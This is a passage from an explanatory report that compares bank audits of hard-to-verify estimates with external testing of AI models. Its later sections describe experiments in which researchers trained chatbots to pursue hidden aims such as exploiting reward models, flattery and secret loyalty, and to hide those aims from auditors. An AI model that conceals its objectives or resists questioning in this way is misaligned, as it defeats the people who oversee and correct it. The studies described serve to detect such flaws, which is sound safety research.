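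The lack of a price that the auditor can observe seems to raise audit fees. The European results make it unlikely that fair value itself raises them. An auditor may prefer a market price to a historical cost that needs several adjustments.

### Risks that auditors noticed late

Auditors can respond only to difficulties they notice, and before the financial crisis they may have missed some. Zhang, Monroe and colleagues (2011) examined the audit fees of banks that securitised loans in *Asset Securitizations and Audit Effort*. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate entity, which raises the money by issuing securities in ranked slices, with the lowest slice absorbing the first losses. The bank often keeps part of the risk, for example by promising to cover some of these losses, and records a "retained interest" in its accounts. Retained interests usually have no market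 price, so banks value them using their own assumptions about defaults, early repayments and discount rates.

Zhang and colleagues studied 2,424 annual audits of 452 American bank holding companies from 2003 to 2009. They found no clear link between retained interests and audit fees for 2003 to 2006 as a whole, but from 2007 on, banks with larger retained interests paid higher audit fees. Among banks that securitised loans, retained interests averaged 0.5% of total assets. The estimates imply that retained interests of that size raised the fee by about 0.5% before the crisis and 3.6% after it began.

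Retained interests had always been hard to value, so this suggests that auditors respond to the difficulty they perceive. But retained interests also became riskier as borrowers defaulted, and auditors may have reacted to that instead. The evidence is also thin, because only 196 of the audits involved retained interests, and in separate yearly estimates the link was about as strong in 2003 as in 2008. Zhang and colleagues called their results inconclusive.

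Tanyi and Cathey (2024) found that auditors were more responsive to bank risks after the crisis than before it, which fits the idea that they learned from it. Yu (2018), in *2018-2019 AFAANZ Grant Report*, summarises a working paper that compares the crisis with the years after it. Audit fees in general fell during the crisis, but banks paid more for the same proportion of fair-valued assets than they did later. Level 1 assets accounted for most of this difference. Yu suggests that fees for Levels 2 and 3 already reflected high uncertainty. Quoted prices may also have become harder to trust during the market turmoil, which would have made Level 1 values harder to verify even though their label stayed the same.

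Auditors also seem to have looked at the wrong quantity. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, fees did not rise with the total loans banks had securitised, and during the crisis they were lower at banks that had securitised more. This is consistent with auditors accepting that the bank had sold the loans and kept only the risk shown in its retained interests. Citigroup reported retained interests of $25.8 billion at the end of 2006. In December 2007 it took back $49 billion of assets it had securitised, which had been worth $87 billion in August. An auditor could have valued Citigroup's retained interests correctly and still missed most of this exposure.

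### Audits of banks that supervisors also check

Government supervisors inspect American banks on site every 12 to 18 months and review their accounts, controls and reserves for bad loans. Much of this overlaps with an auditor's work. Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan's *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?* (2017) tested whether auditors do less as a result. It compared listed banks with lenders that take no deposits and are not inspected by bank supervisors, and with other companies whose customers owe them large sums.

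Banks paid lower audit fees than the comparison companies, and their auditors finished sooner after the end of the financial year. Both differences were larger when regulation and supervision were more intense, measured, for example, by federal regulators' budgets. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that auditors rely partly on the supervisors' work, though they could not rule out other differences between the two groups.

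Less audit work did not make banks' accounts worse overall. Banks reported fewer serious weaknesses in their controls and corrected past accounts less often. In the audit risk model, supervision lowers the risk that material errors arise (inherent risk) and the risk that a bank's own controls miss them (control risk), so the auditor can accept a higher risk that the audit misses them (detection risk).

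However, some problems seem to have gone undetected. Banks were more likely than the comparison companies to report small increases in profit, and they had longer runs of rising profits. Ghosh and colleagues treat these patterns as signs of earnings management, in which a company adjusts its accounts to make its profits look better or steadier. Supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank is sound, and small adjustments to profits have little effect on that. But investors care about these adjustments, and auditors who relied on the supervisors were apparently less likely to catch them.

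Government institutes already test some frontier AI models. If an institute has thoroughly tested a model for biological risks, an auditor could reasonably do less of that testing. But the institute's tests would not justify skipping checks on whether the developer follows its own policy.

Supervision does not always reduce audit fees. *The Effect of Regulation and Financial Distress on Banks' Auditor Fees* reports that banks' audit fees rose significantly with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis, and that the usual control variables did not explain the rise. New rules can give auditors more to check even when they also increase supervision.

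### Whether higher fees mean more work

These studies measure fees, which are an imperfect guide to how much work auditors do. In Simunic's model, the fee covers the auditor's expected losses as well as the work, so it can rise without any extra work. Assets that are hard to verify raise both parts of the fee, because they take longer to check and leave more room for a mistake that leads to a lawsuit.

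Alexeyeva and Mejia-Likosova found that the link between uncertain assets and audit fees was stronger in European countries with stricter regulation. They attribute this to auditors working harder where lawsuits could cost them more. But auditors would also charge more for bearing the risk of costlier lawsuits, and the fees do not show how much of the increase paid for extra work.

If the bank's fee rises by $49,000 because it has far more Level 3 assets, the increase would pay for about 240 more hours of work at an assumed rate of $200 an hour, or about 120 hours if the auditor brings in valuation experts at $400 an hour. If the auditor only adds a charge for risk, the bank gets no extra work. The regression would give the same coefficient in all three cases. Similarly, the specialists in the study by Ettredge and colleagues may have spent more time on fair-valued assets or only charged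 more for their expertise.

*Auditor Conservatism and Banks' Measurement Uncertainty during the Financial Crisis* suggests that bank auditors raised their fees more to maintain the quality of the accounts than to cover the risk from clients' aggressive choices. This supports the view that higher fees reflect more audit effort, at least for American banks in those years.

Auditors can also respond to assets that are hard to value by trying to keep them out of the accounts. *Auditors' Influence on Transfers of Fair-Valued Instruments* found that banks with a Big 4 auditor moved fewer assets into Level 3, though only among smaller banks. Fee studies can easily miss this response. If auditors resist the most doubtful valuations, the remaining Level 3 assets are the ones they were willing to accept, and the fees for these may understate how hard the rest would have been to audit. An AI safety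 assessor could similarly persuade a developer to narrow a sweeping claim. The published claim would then take less work to check and could be more accurate.

Even if higher fees did mean more work, they would not necessarily mean better audits. Mohrmann and colleagues cite evidence on both sides, all of it about fees higher than a company's characteristics would predict. Blankley and colleagues (2012) found that companies paying such fees were less likely to have to correct their accounts later, as one would expect from more thorough audits. But Kanagaretnam and colleagues (2010) found that small banks paying such fees tended to set aside too little money for bad loans, and concluded that a generous fee can make an auditor less independent.

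### How investors read a high fee

If auditors' extra work makes Level 3 values more reliable, investors should trust these values more when a bank pays an unusually high audit fee. To test this, Mohrmann and colleagues used their equation to predict each bank's fee. They defined the "abnormal" fee as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted fees. They then examined how the abnormal fee related to Tobin's Q, which they calculated as the market value of the bank's shares plus its liabilities, divided by the total assets in its accounts. Q falls if investors think an asset is worth less than its value in the accounts.

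At banks with normal audit fees, a dollar of Level 3 assets was associated with about 26 cents less market value than a dollar of assets at historical cost. At banks that paid 20% more than predicted, the gap was about 31 cents. Unusually high fees were thus associated with less investor trust in Level 3 values, though they had no clear link to bank value in general.

Investors may have taken a high fee as a sign that the auditor had found something worrying, or auditors and investors may have reacted separately to the same problem. The result held when Mohrmann and colleagues considered several other explanations, including manipulation of loan reserves and the difficulty of selling the bank's shares. But when they analysed each year separately, the effect of abnormal fees was statistically significant only in 2008, so it may reflect the crisis more than how investors normally read audit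 fees.

Investors seem to have responded better to the auditor's identity. Earlier studies that Mohrmann and colleagues cite found a smaller discount on Level 3 assets at banks with a Big 4 auditor, and at banks whose auditor worked from a larger office. Mohrmann and colleagues found higher market values at banks whose auditor had a larger share of the bank audit market. The auditor's reputation may have reassured investors, or stronger banks may have hired better-known auditors. Investors could see who did the audit and what it cost, but not how much work it involved. Mohrmann and colleagues concluded that a bank would have to disclose more than its fee to convince investors that its audit was unusually thorough.

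### What data on hours would add

Researchers use audit fees largely because they cannot see audit hours, so hours would be the obvious thing to disclose. If hours rose in step with a bank's Level 3 assets, that would greatly strengthen the case that auditors work harder on values that are hard to verify. If fees rose and hours did not, auditors would be charging more for risk or for more expensive staff.

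Total hours alone would not show whether an auditor had moved time from bad loans to Level 3 values, as Mohrmann and colleagues suspect some did. Hours for each type of asset would reveal the change, and a breakdown by staff would show whether valuation experts or junior auditors did the work.

Ghosh and colleagues used the time an auditor takes to sign off as a second measure of effort. Unlike fees, this time doesn't include any charge for risk, but a large team can do more work in fewer days. Mohrmann and colleagues included a similar measure, the number of days between the end of the financial year and the bank's report. They found no link between this delay and fees after accounting for the bank's other characteristics, so fees and delays cannot both be good measures of effort.

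An auditor could spend hundreds of hours on a bank's valuation model and still have no market price to compare the result with, so more hours would not guarantee a better audit. Christensen and colleagues (2012), whom Mohrmann and colleagues cite, argued that Level 3 values may be too complex and uncertain for a high-quality audit to be possible at all. Hours would still measure auditors' effort more directly than fees do, so outside assessors of AI could publish the hours they spent on each safety claim, along with the staff and access they had.

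## What auditors do with estimates they cannot confirm

A figure in a company's accounts is an estimate if nobody can count it or look it up, so the company has to rely on assumptions. Examples include Level 3 values, an insurer's reserves for future claims, and the likely cost of a lawsuit. Auditing standards set out how to test such figures, and interviews and regulators' inspections give some idea of what auditors do in practice.

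Suppose a bank holds private loans, all Level 3 assets, and values them at $400 million using a 9% discount rate. If the rate rose by one percentage point, the loans would lose about 4% of their value, or $16 million. The auditor has set materiality at $5 million.

### Three ways to test an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors of companies listed in the United States three methods for testing accounting estimates, which they may use alone or together. *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* allows the same three. It is issued by the IAASB, which writes auditing standards for much of the world outside the United States.

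One method is to test the bank's own process. The auditor compares the loan amounts and due dates in the bank's model with the contracts, decides whether the model suits this kind of loan, and repeats the calculation. The significant assumptions are harder to test. These include any that move the estimate a lot when they change a little, that management could easily bias, or that involve data nobody can observe. The 9% discount rate fits all three descriptions. The auditor has to judge whether the bank has a reasonable basis for the rate and whether it is consistent with market information, the bank's past experience and its other estimates. A bank that expected few defaults on these loans but many on similar ones elsewhere in its accounts would have to explain the difference.

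Alternatively, the auditor can make an independent estimate and compare it with the bank's. This may mean building a new model, or only putting a different discount rate into the bank's model. The auditor needs a reasonable basis for any new assumption and has to test anything taken from the bank, since both estimates would share any error in it. The auditor's estimate may be a range if the evidence supports it and every outcome in it is reasonable.

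The auditor can also look at what happened after the date of the accounts. If the bank sold a tenth of the loans six weeks later for 4% less than their recorded value, that would be strong evidence against the 9% rate, unless market interest rates had risen. The PCAOB warns that the longer the gap, the more likely it is that conditions have changed. A later sale comes closer than the other methods to confirming a value, but Level 3 assets are seldom sold before the auditor has to sign. The international standard also requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. This can expose a bank that has been too optimistic for years, though a good record does not prove that this year's figure is right.

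An outside assessor of an AI model can use rough equivalents of all three methods by checking how the developer ran its tests, running new tests, and following what happens after release.

### More evidence for harder estimates

Both standards call for more work when an estimate is harder to verify. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor has to gather more evidence as the assessed risk of a material error rises. The PCAOB generally considers this risk lower for Level 1 values than for Level 2 or Level 3 values. When an outside pricing service supplies a value and no recent trades exist, the auditor has to do additional work on the service's method and inputs.

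Auditors who follow the international standard assess inherent risk and control risk separately, as in the audit risk model. *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a flowchart of the requirements from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), lists three things that raise inherent risk: estimation uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity. These do not always occur together. An interest-rate swap can require a complex calculation even when everyone agrees on its value, while the cost of losing a lawsuit may be extremely uncertain but require no calculation. IFAC's *Auditing Accounting Estimates*, a guide to applying the standard, explains that the type, timing and amount of audit work vary with the estimation uncertainty and the assessed risk.

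The rules therefore require more checking for claims that are harder to verify, but they do not specify how many hours or tests a given degree of uncertainty calls for. The auditor also chooses the method, and may respond to a very uncertain estimate by testing the company's process in more detail, without making an independent estimate.

### When the range is wider than materiality

The bank's auditor can follow all of these rules and still be unable to confirm the value to within $5 million. A one-point change in the discount rate moves the value by $16 million, more than three times materiality. To get within $5 million, the auditor would need to know the right rate to within about 0.3 of a percentage point (5 ÷ 16). Nobody can observe that rate, and two competent valuers' estimates of it could easily differ by more than 0.3 points.

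Suppose the auditor studies all the available evidence and concludes that any rate from 8% to 10% is reasonable. The loans could then be worth from about $384 million to $416 million. If the bank earns $100 million a year and counts changes in the loans' value as profit, its choice of rate within that range could move its profit by about $32 million.

The bank has slightly more room than this. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2010) reports an experiment on how auditors decide whether to make a client change a fair value. According to the journal version, the auditors measured an error from the nearest end of their own range, as a strict reading of the standards requires, rather than from the middle. If the bank recorded the loans at $420 million, the error would therefore be $4 million, which is below materiality, even though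 the figure is $20 million above the middle of the range. On this loan portfolio alone, the auditor could accept any value between about $379 million and $421 million.

Some real estimates are much less certain. Using companies' published figures, Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) found that very small changes in inputs, all within a reasonable range, could move some values by up to 50 times the materiality that the largest audit firms typically use, according to *An Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions Related to Fair Value Estimates*. For an auditor with materiality of $5 million, that would be a swing of $250 million. This is the largest effect in the study, so it does not show how common such swings are.

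### Doubt that work removes and doubt that remains

None of this makes careful auditing pointless, because much of the doubt about an estimate comes from things the auditor can check.

| Source of doubt about the loans | Work that reduces it | What remains after good work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts or due dates in the model | Comparing the model with the contracts | Almost nothing |
| A mistake in the calculation | Recalculating, or building a second model | Very little |
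| A discount rate out of line with the market | Comparing it with rates on similar loans | A range of reasonable rates |
| Whether the borrowers will repay | Studying their accounts and past payments | Most of the doubt, until the loans fall due |

Before looking at similar loans, the auditor might have accepted any discount rate from 7% to 11%, a range of about $64 million. The comparison halves this to $32 million. Sending a second team to study the same loans would not halve it again. The auditor would need new information, such as a sale or a default, and without it can only describe the remaining range.

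This remaining doubt differs from detection risk because the bank may have made no error for the auditor to miss. Its 9% rate may have been reasonable on the evidence, even if the loans turn out to be worth $16 million less. But an auditor can also blame uncertainty for doubt that more work would have removed. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a range is wide because nobody could know more or because the auditor stopped early.

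### What auditors do in practice

*Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) suggests that auditors often do stop early. The researchers interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems with estimates persisted after auditors and regulators had worked hard to fix them. The auditors mostly checked the parts of management's model one by one and seldom formed their own view of the value. In the example, such an auditor would trace the loan amounts to the contracts and the 9% to a memo from the bank's treasury department. Every item would match a document, but the auditor might never ask whether anyone would buy the loans at that price.

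Griffith and colleagues attribute this more to institutional pressures than to individual carelessness. A likely reason is that an auditor can easily document a check against a contract, while an independent judgement is easier for a client or an inspector to dispute. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how common the habit is, but regulators have found a similar weakness in their inspections.

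*Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements* (Cannon and Bedard, 2017) followed difficult valuations through individual audits, from the first risk assessment to the final changes in the accounts. Auditors rated inherent risk higher when estimates were more uncertain, and these ratings predicted where they later found problems. So auditors seem to be fairly good at recognising which estimates need attention. Valuation specialists were the most productive at finding problems, which suggests that who does the extra work matters as well as how much is done.

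Auditors and clients discussed an adjustment to the accounts more often when the auditor had found problems or still had concerns after testing, but companies seldom recorded one. Only better supporting evidence and a wider spread of problems explained the adjustments that reduced profit; the auditor's remaining concern about uncertainty did not.

Infrequent adjustments could mean that most of the values were reasonable, but they are also consistent with wide ranges of reasonable values. An auditor who suspects that the bank's loans are worth $390 million cannot insist on that figure if $400 million is also reasonable. Auditors may therefore have the weakest grounds for demanding changes to the estimates they work on most.

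### What inspectors find

Audit regulators inspect a selection of finished audits and report where the auditor fell short of the standards. The widest collection of results is the *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which covers audits by member firms of six global networks. Inspectors reviewed the work on estimates in 498 audits of listed companies and similar bodies, and found a significant deficiency in 112 (22%). That was the highest rate among the survey's 17 subjects, up from 16% the year before. Internal controls had the next highest rate, at 14%.

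The most common fault, in 95 of the 166 inspection findings on estimates, was failing to assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including failing to consider evidence against them. Another 31 findings concerned data that the auditor had not tested enough. More or better work could have corrected these faults, so the inspections suggest that many auditors stop well before reaching the limit of what can be known.

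The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) describes similar failings among auditors of smaller companies. Some tested significant assumptions only by asking the company about them and repeating its arithmetic. Others did not identify the significant assumptions or find out how management had analysed the effect of changing them. PCAOB staff also warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

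A finding means only that the auditor's work did not meet the standards, not that the accounts were wrong. Even whether the work met the standards can be a matter of opinion. *Mind the Gap* (Glover, Taylor and Wu, 2019), which draws on evidence from experienced auditors, concluded that auditors and inspectors interpret the standards differently and disagree about how much evidence a complex fair value needs. Auditors have an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible for estimates in particular, because the standards do not specify how much evidence is enough.

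The latest American results look much better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that in 8% of the Big 4 audits the PCAOB reviewed in its 2025 inspections, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. These figures cover all parts of the audits, not only estimates. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, and inadequate testing of an estimate was among the most common faults at both. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that inspectors found only three deficient audits out of 64 at EY, one of the Big 4, but that the faults included work on insurance reserves.

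EY attributes the fall in the rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may instead have become more lenient. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at about 1 in 14,000, but concedes that the inspection process is secret and that any explanation is speculative. The calculation treats the inspected audits as random draws, which they are not, so a change in which audits the inspectors picked could have produced part of the fall.

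Inspectors can review only a few audits and want to find the bad ones, so they have good reason to select by risk rather than at random. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), staff selected some audits at random and others by risk. That year's priorities included regional banks and mutual funds with Level 3 investments. Within each audit, staff usually reviewed the more complex areas and those where auditors had often failed before. The deficiency rate among inspected audits is therefore a poor guide to the rate among all audits. Suppose that one audit in ten is risky, and that 40% of the risky audits and 10% of the others are deficient. The rate across all audits is 13%, but inspectors who take 80% of their sample from the risky group will report 34%.

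The same reasoning applies to the 22% for estimates. Regulators in different countries choose audits differently, and IFIAR cautions that its survey does not measure changes in audit quality. The ranking of subjects is probably more reliable than the rates, since estimates had the highest rate in each of the last five surveys.

### Publishing the range

If the auditor cannot remove the remaining uncertainty, the company could at least disclose it. The bank would report its loans at $400 million and add that discount rates from 8% to 10% give values from $384 million to $416 million. At present, a bank whose loans could be worth $16 million more or less may report the same single figure as a bank whose loans are certain to within $1 million. Investors could tell them apart if both reported ranges. ACCA, an international accountancy body, has argued for a new approach to measuring uncertainty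 in accounts to help the board committees that oversee audits.

Critics usually object that accepting any estimate within a range weakens the auditor's verdict. Readers want to know whether the figure is right, and a wide enough range makes almost any figure acceptable. A company that has disclosed its uncertainty can also argue that it has already warned investors and does not need to change the number.

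Griffin's experiment gives this reply some support. The auditors were most likely to demand a change when a fair value was both highly subjective and very imprecise, which is when one would want them to be strict. The extra strictness disappeared when the company disclosed more about the value. The auditors apparently treated disclosure as a substitute for correction. An experiment cannot show how often this happens in real audits, where auditors also have to think about lawsuits and inspectors.

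The objection is only partly right about the bank's loans. An opinion accurate to within $5 million was never possible, so publishing the range only removes a false impression of precision. The loss Griffin found is more serious, because readers miss a correction that the auditor would have demanded without the disclosure. An auditor could reduce that danger by settling the recorded figure before seeing the proposed disclosure. The range would then need its own audit, since a bank defending a doubtful $415 million would have a strong reason to publish a wide one.

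## Experiments on what model testers can find

Financial auditors seldom learn how many errors they have missed, but researchers who study AI testing can measure what testers miss by training a flaw into a model, keeping it secret from them and counting how many find it. These experiments also give some idea of how much extra access and better tools help.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a chatbot the aim of exploiting faults in reward models to get high scores, even when this made its answers worse.

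The researchers first trained the chatbot on invented documents about 52 faults that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then taught it to exploit all but five of these faults. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

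Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and explain it. They did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could work with the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim in time. The fourth team could only query the model, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training documents, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

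This result favours deeper access, but only four teams took part. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the team with the least access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The experiment also cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the same three teams had both. The training data may have been unusually helpful, since the researchers had planted the aim using documents about the faults the model exploited. If a model picked up an aim that nobody intended, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

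### Automated auditors

Hiring teams of experts to repeat an audit hundreds of times would be too expensive, so researchers have built AI agents to investigate instead. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one on the same chatbot in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. It found the hidden aim in about 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

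The largest set of such tests is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

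| What the automated auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and records of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a tool that makes the model begin its answers with chosen words | About 35% |
| The same tool, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts for it | 51.6% |
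| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

With ordinary chat, the auditor missed the behaviour in 64.5% of its investigations, which is its detection risk in the terms of the audit risk model. The best tool lowered this to 42%. Both figures are far above the 12.5% that the assessor in the sandbox example could accept.

A real audit would be harder in some respects. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, and the automated auditor knew this. It could also be wrong nine times out of ten and still count as successful. The success rates do not show how often it would accuse a model with nothing wrong. Suppose it never did, and someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model had such a behaviour. That chance would still be 39% after an investigation using ordinary chat found nothing, or 30% after one using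 the best tool.

Access to the models' internals helped the automated auditor less than the four-team experiment might suggest. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. Sometimes it hardly used the tool, or could not tell a useful clue from noise or turn the clue into a guess. A more capable auditor might have gained more from the same access. The four-team experiment also gave human experts the training data, which the automated auditor did not get.

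Using two different methods can reveal more than using one method twice. Investigations using ordinary chat found a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 cases, while those using records from the testing program found it in 41. Chat did better on a behaviour concerning animal welfare, with 60 successes to 37 for the records. If investigations fail independently, one of each kind would find the deference 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two using chat alone. The same pair would find the animal welfare behaviour 97% of the time.

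### Planted flaws and natural ones

How easily the auditor found a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for the other models. Both groups had the same behaviours, so most of the difference came from the training. A flaw that arises naturally, during months of training with many different goals, may resemble neither kind of planted behaviour.

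Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers add them in a short burst of training at the end, and earlier work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that fairly simple techniques can recover traces of such training from some models. Testers also know that each model has a single planted flaw, which the researchers can describe in a sentence. An unintended tendency might be spread across many situations, and nobody might be able to say beforehand what would count as finding it.

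On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, which made the audits harder. A natural flaw might come without concealment. Some planted behaviours may also be too faint for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. Only seven met the standard, which was to show the planted behaviour in more than half of responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

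The researchers then tried their own auditing method, which further trains a limited number of the model's parameters, and it worked on all seven models. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, and the check had already removed the models whose behaviour was hardest to see. Success rates from planted flaws are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating the detection risk of a real audit.

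### What access, information and time add

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. They combine the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and ask how each could reduce missed findings, where testers don't notice a dangerous ability, and false findings, where they overestimate what a model can do.

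Testers who can use only the public product may miss an ability because the product's filters block their questions or the model refuses to answer. A version without these protections helps them tell whether the model lacks the ability or is only refusing. Testers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can also get more precise results from fewer trials. If a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 times, a tester who can only sample answers would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can see the probabilities may need a single query. The reduction in trials is much smaller for long tasks, which a model can complete in very many ways.

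Information about a model helps testers interpret what they see. The model's hidden instructions may show that it didn't answer a question because the developer had told it not to, and the developer's own test results may reveal gaps in what the developer looked for. Such information can also prevent false findings, as can time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on existing methods. They can find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or rerun tests that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as adequate for most model evaluations. If testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases differs from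 the one the testers examined.

An assessor cannot always substitute one of these resources for another. Extra documents help little if the assessor has no time to read them. Probabilities can make up for some lost time by reducing the number of trials. Even a complete description of the training data may not help a tester find a hidden trigger through queries alone. These claims seem plausible, but Charnock and colleagues base them on earlier research and do not measure how many more flaws testers would find in a fourth week. The best evidence would come from giving similar teams the same model and different amounts of time.

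METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows that outsiders can reach a different conclusion when they have more information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. When METR added data on Anthropic's unreleased models, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Further testing of the public models could not have supplied that data. Readers of the public report still have less information than METR, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

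### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model can score low because it lacks ability or because of poor elicitation, and better elicitation can raise the score substantially without any change to the model. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 40% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models using ordinary chat, and 87% using the best tool.

The computing budget also affects what testers find. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models' hacking ability. To compare models fairly, AISI limited each to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. It said this limit was fairly low and that the scores understated what the models could do. In other experiments, it had allowed up to 100 million tokens. The most recent models gained most from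 a larger budget, so a fixed limit may understate progress as well as ability.

Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too soon. In AISI's tests, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview broke into a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before. If its real success rate is 30%, a tester who tried once would have a 70% chance of missing the ability. The tester would need nine attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

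When testers fail to find an ability in a model, the result means more if they have shown that their methods work elsewhere. They could first use the same prompts, tools and budget on a model known to have the ability. If they succeed there nine times out of ten, failure on a new model is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability, at least if the new model is no harder to work with. Without such a check, a low score gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, and a safety claim needs an upper limit.

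### A laboratory trial with novices

A developer's claim that its model gives little help with biological weapons is about what people can do with the model, which written questions cannot measure directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with AI models in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

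The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus common in gene therapy. Nobody gave them a method or told them which materials they needed. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

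Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.759). But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate.

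Results on individual tasks suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped least when participants had to design pieces of DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences.

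A developer could fairly cite this trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but not as evidence that the models gave no help, because the data are compatible with the models more than doubling novices' chance of success. Someone has to decide before the trial how large an increase is acceptable, much as an auditor sets materiality.

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, after newer models had superseded the ones they tested. Anyone deciding whether to release a model that February had good evidence about its predecessors but had to guess how much the new model differed from them.

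Developers can get quicker answers by asking people how much a model helped. In Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, according to the company's report as quoted by Mowshowitz. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such estimates. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it helped less.

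### When models pass nearly every test

A test cannot show that a model's ability falls below some limit if the model passes almost everything in it. METR ran into this problem when measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR fits a curve relating task length to the model's success rate and finds where it crosses 50%. The estimate becomes unreliable if the model fails too few tasks to show where its success rate drops.

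In January 2026, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models could do most of its test tasks. By April, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, models would take about 16 months to improve that much.

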